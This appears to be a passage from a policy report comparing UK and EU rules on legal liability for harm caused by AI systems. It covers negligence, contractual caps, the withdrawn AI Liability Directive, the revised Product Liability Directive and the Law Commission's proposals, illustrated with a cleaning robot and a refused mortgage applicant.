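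However, the Taskforce was trying to establish what the law is, while the Institute was arguing about what it should be. Whittaker says the statement does not propose reforms. The law can be clear about who pays and still put the cost on a company that could not have prevented the harm. The Taskforce used the Institute's list of supply chain participants, from data providers to affected third parties.

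On contract, the Taskforce says that companies in a supply chain are free to divide risks and limit liability as they see fit. For the recruitment agency, this means the law will normally enforce the £12,000 cap. The Institute had complained about this freedom, so the Taskforce's statement largely confirms the Institute's description of the problem.

The Taskforce thinks that developers, as well as careless deployers, could be liable in negligence. Developers of narrow-purpose applications may often owe duties of care. In most circumstances, foundation model developers are less likely to be liable for uses of their models that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

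There is good reason to treat foundation model developers this way, because they can't test a general-purpose model for every use, and the possibility of liability encourages their customers to test their own products. But this approach also means that the more general a model is, the harder it is to show that its developer should have foreseen a particular harm. A developer whose model supports thousands of products may therefore face less liability for a flaw than the companies that built those products, even if only the developer could have corrected it.

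The protection is not complete. Whittaker says these developers' position depends on whether they could have foreseen the particular use. Using a language model to sort job applications may once have been a surprise, but a developer would find it difficult to say so in 2026. The Taskforce also thinks that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI that acts autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that courts are supposed to extend the law to new situations gradually. The exact limits of liability will therefore depend on which cases people bring.

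Under several other rules in the statement, the affected person would also claim against the deployer. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf will generally be liable if the chatbot negligently misleads someone. An NHS trust owes its patients a duty it can't delegate, so it can't escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. This helps patients, who can sue the trust without first working out which of several technology companies made the mistake.

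Mills & Reeve reports that the trust may be able to claim a contribution towards the compensation from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. This is the nearest thing in existing law to what the Institute wanted, since the trust compensates the patient first and then passes the cost to the company at fault. However, the developer must also be liable to the patient, which may be hard to show for a foundation model, and the Act allows the trust's contract with the developer to exclude the right to a contribution. A large NHS trust might be able to refuse such a term, but a small recruitment agency probably could not.

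Proving causation remains difficult when several companies contributed to a harm. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The Taskforce added in the final statement that a court may instead ask whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage. This could help a claimant injured by a combination of a flawed model and careless use of it. Mills & Reeve still expects causation to be among the most heavily litigated questions about AI.

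Professionals can't always avoid these risks by refusing to use AI. They could be negligent for relying on an unsuitable tool, but Whittaker points out that they could also be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. As AI use becomes more common, a small firm of architects or solicitors will find it harder to reject a supplier's terms, which strengthens the Institute's point about bargaining power.

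### *Guardrails for growth*

The Commons business committee was less optimistic than the Taskforce. *Guardrails for growth* lists liability and redress among the gaps in the UK's framework and covers them in about a page. The committee was recommending changes to the law, so its conclusion is compatible with the Taskforce's account of the present law.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out five approaches that it thought might all be necessary. The closest to Recommendation 8 is a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This duty would apply regardless of the developer's contracts, so the £12,000 cap would not limit a regulator's fine. However, it would not necessarily help the agency or the rejected applicants. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, the authorities can prosecute an employer for breaching the Act's general duties, but an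 injured worker cannot sue for that breach and has to find another legal ground.

Any new duty would also be difficult to enforce abroad. The committee noted that companies in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. It was particularly concerned about Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A British start-up that downloads one for free may have no practical way to recover money from its developer, whatever Parliament decides about liability. The remaining options may be to leave the loss with the start-up, leave it with the start-up's customers, or require somebody to insure against it.

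The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI on 30 November 2026, in answer to a question from the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The principles are human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Byrne told Burnham that they echoed many of the committee's own principles, but none of the four is about liability. Faster incident reporting could help the recruitment agency prove that its supplier knew about a flaw, but the agency would still recover only £12,000 if the cap held.

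## EU liability proposals and UK product liability reform

The European Commission had already published two detailed drafts on liability when the Ada Lovelace Institute called for clearer liability law in July 2023, but Davies's report mentions neither. For the EU, its summary of AI rules abroad describes only the AI Act, which gives people harmed by AI systems no right to compensation. Davies does not appear to have commented publicly on EU liability law since then, so the comparison between Recommendation 8 and EU law is not Davies's own. It relies on the laws themselves and on *AI liability in Europe* (Wendehorst, 2022), which the Institute published in September 2022, just before the drafts came out. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna, had co-written an expert report on AI liability for the Commission in 2019.

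### The cleaning robot and the credit score

In one of Wendehorst's examples, an autonomous cleaning robot knocks someone over in a public place. If a human cleaner had done this, the injured person could easily show negligence, and the cleaner's employer would often have to pay. But nobody can sue a robot, and many European courts refuse to treat one like an employee. So the injured person has to prove either that the robot's owner was careless, for example by not installing updates, or that the robot was defective. If they can't prove either, they are worse off than if a human cleaner had knocked them over.

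In another example, a bank refuses someone credit because its AI scoring system is flawed. The customer may have to sell a business cheaply to raise cash, or may suffer discrimination without losing any money. The customer can't claim under product liability law, because it normally covers only injuries and property damage. The bank may also escape liability if it bought the system from a recognised company and used it properly. Wendehorst calls this an "accountability gap" that lets companies "hide behind the AI".

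Wendehorst proposed a general rule making a company as responsible for its AI system's mistakes as it is for an employee's. The expert group and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had supported this rule, but the European Commission left it out of its public consultation.

English law has a similar gap. According to Whittaker, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable (liable for another person's wrongdoing) for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. An employer can be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI, but an automated refusal may not involve an employee. AWO's mortgage applicant, marked down because of biometric data, is in much the same position as Wendehorst's bank customer, but at least has a claim under the Equality Act if the lender discriminated, even if nobody was careless.

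### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission published its two proposals on 28 September 2022. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission plans new product liability and AI compensation rules* explains that one would update manufacturers' strict liability for defective products, and the other would partly harmonise national liability rules for AI. Both were proposed as directives, which set a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation.

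The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims that depend on fault. National law would still mostly determine what counted as fault and which losses could be compensated, but the directive would make these claims easier to prove in two ways.

One was access to evidence. Someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could ask its developer or deployer for evidence and, if they refused, go to court. The court could order disclosure if the claim was plausible and the evidence was necessary and proportionate. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume it had breached its duty of care. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the mortgage applicant could have used this procedure.

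The other was a rebuttable presumption, a fact that a court assumes until the other side disproves it. If a lender ignored a legal duty to check its scoring system for errors, the applicant would normally have to prove that this failure led to the low score. Under the directive, the court could presume that it did if this was reasonably likely. The applicant would still have to prove that the low score caused the loss, and the lender could try to show that a proper check would not have changed the score. Shoosmiths' *Commission publishes AI liability rules* says victims would not have had to describe in detail how the harm came about, which the average consumer would struggle to do.

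The directive covered any loss that national law compensates, including purely financial loss and discrimination, although Wendehorst had predicted that it would do little for people like the refused bank customer. But it did not close the accountability gap. The presumption applied only once the court had found or presumed fault, so a bank that had met all its duties would still not have to pay.

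The directive would not have bound the UK. But it would have applied to British companies that supplied AI systems in the EU, as Blake Morgan's *European Commission proposes the 'AI Liability Directive'* (2023) pointed out three months before Davies's report.

The proposed directive never became law. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The Commission said it would consider making another proposal or taking a different approach. Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the directive. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted one committee's opinion on it, had called it premature, while Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on it, objected to the withdrawal.

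Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, examined the directive as an incentive for companies to make generative AI safer, as well as a way to compensate people. Creating that incentive is also the main purpose of Recommendation 8. Without the directive, fault-based claims still depend on each country's own law.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

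The Commission's other proposal became law in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?*. The new law applies only to products that go on the market after that date, so someone injured by a robot sold in 2025 will have to rely on the old rules.

Under both the old and new rules, a manufacturer is strictly liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and this causes certain kinds of damage. The revised directive extends the definition of "product" to software, including updates and AI, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to provide the updates needed to keep a product safe.

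The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

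It is unclear how much difference this will make in accidents like the one with the cleaning robot. Wendehorst doubted that a judge would ask for a technical analysis of the code after a robot suddenly knocked someone over, since the accident itself suggests a defect. The presumptions should matter more when a fault is hard to see. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, for example, the patient can't tell whether the tool was defective or whether even a good one might have missed the tumour.

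The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. Its preamble says that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable. The mortgage applicant would therefore get no compensation under the directive, even if everyone agreed that the scoring software was a faulty product.

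### The Consumer Protection Act 1987

The UK's strict liability rules are in Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's original directive of 1985. The UK has therefore kept a version of the rules the EU is replacing. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, losses usually "lie where they fall" unless someone was negligent or promised to achieve a particular result, and the Act is the key exception to this.

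The person injured by the robot can already claim against the manufacturer under the Act, because the AI is part of a physical product. But they have to prove the defect without the new EU presumptions. The manufacturer also has a "development risks" defence if the scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) calls this defence very limited.

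The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) responded that the Taskforce's legal statement was "misleading" in its view that AI would not be expected to complicate product liability cases. APIL argued that AI would make it even harder to identify the right defendant. If the cleaning robot's cameras, navigation software and updates come from different companies, the injured person may not know which of them to sue. They can claim against the manufacturer of the finished robot, but that is less useful if that company has gone out of business.

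The gap for software is more serious. If a phone app miscalculates a diabetic's insulin dose, the patient could be hurt as badly as the person the robot knocked over. But the Act probably doesn't cover standalone software, so the patient would have to prove that the developer was careless. According to Whittaker, the Taskforce accepted that this gap might need legislation.

### The Law Commission's consultation

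Reform has been slow. Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025) describes a "false start" in 2023, when the government raised possible changes in a consultation on product safety. The Law Commission announced a review in 2025. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (December 2025) asked for reforms that would better achieve the purposes of the rules, particularly for emerging technology such as AI.

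The consultation paper came out on 8 October 2026, and responses are due by 14 January 2027. Under the main provisional proposals listed on the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, the definition of a product would include software and AI systems, whether built into a device or supplied digitally, and a download would count as a supply. The diabetic could then bring a strict liability claim against the app's developer.

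The Law Commission also wants to extend liability to online marketplaces, companies that store and deliver products for sellers, and the UK representatives of overseas manufacturers. This could give a claimant someone in the UK to sue when the developer is in the United States or China, though it might not help if a company downloads a free model directly from a foreign developer.

The Law Commission says that claimants can face "significant evidential hurdles", especially in complex technical cases. It proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, together with a "risk-sharing mechanism", for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. Developers often can't explain exactly why a neural network produced a particular result. A court could regard this as a normal feature of AI rather than an exceptional difficulty, in which case the presumption would be of little use in the cases that prompted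 the reform.

The Law Commission would keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. The developer of the insulin app might therefore still argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw when it supplied the app. The strength of that argument will depend on how the courts apply the defence to systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

The proposals would also create a new framework for psychiatric harm and allow compensation for damage to data and to property used for both work and private purposes. They do not include financial loss on its own or discrimination. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass any changes.

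The government may go further on insecure software. In its October 2026 budget it promised to consult on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", building on the Law Commission's review. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) notes that the hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Most of that was business loss, which product liability does not normally cover. But the government has not said whether it would let victims sue or only impose duties on software companies, and its promise concerns insecure technology rather than biased or inaccurate AI.

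### The two claimants under each set of rules

| Rules | Person injured by the robot | Refused mortgage applicant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Help with proving a claim against a careless owner or developer | Help with obtaining evidence and linking the lender's fault to the score |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Strict liability claim against the manufacturer, with presumptions of defect and causation | No claim |
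| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Strict liability claim, but the claimant must prove the defect | No claim |
| Law Commission's proposals | Strict liability claim, with a presumption of defect in exceptional cases | No claim for financial loss or discrimination |

The injured person already has a reasonable claim in Britain, and reform would strengthen it. Only the directive that the EU abandoned would have helped the mortgage applicant, who would still have needed some reason to suspect the scoring system before they could ask a court for evidence.

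Product liability does address one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's concerns well. If a small cleaning company operates the robot, the injured person can claim directly against the manufacturer. A contract clause capping the manufacturer's liability to the cleaning company doesn't limit the injured person's claim, because neither the 1987 Act nor the EU directive lets a producer exclude its liability to the injured person. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to find the flaw before it sells the robot.

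Under the rules, the maker of a defective component can also be liable, alongside the maker of the finished product. If an AI model counts as a component, its developer might be strictly liable for a flaw that injures someone, and the claimant would not have to show that the developer should have foreseen the particular use. This would be a significant change from negligence, which gives foundation model developers more protection. But strict liability would also expose British companies that build applications on those models, and they might have to pay first and then try to recover the money from a much larger supplier.

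The reforms would do much less for the people in the Institute's examples, because none of AWO's three scenarios is mainly about physical injury or damaged property. A recruitment agency that has to compensate rejected job applicants would not benefit either, because its loss is purely financial.

Presumptions also don't help someone who can't afford to sue. The New Law Journal (NLJ, 2022) warned that claimants might struggle to find funding under the revised EU directive, particularly in countries where "opt-out" group actions do not cover product liability. In these actions, a representative can sue for everyone affected who hasn't opted out. Wiggin reports that the Law Commission is starting a separate project on whether consumers in England and Wales should have a class actions regime. If such a regime covered their type of claim, borrowers who were refused loans could share the cost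 of comparing a lender's decisions.

Wendehorst's rule would help the mortgage applicant more directly, because the lender would be responsible for a faulty score as if an employee had made the mistake. However, it would put the liability on the deployer, and the Institute was worried that deployers already bore too much of it. A small recruitment agency would still need a way to recover its losses from the developer.
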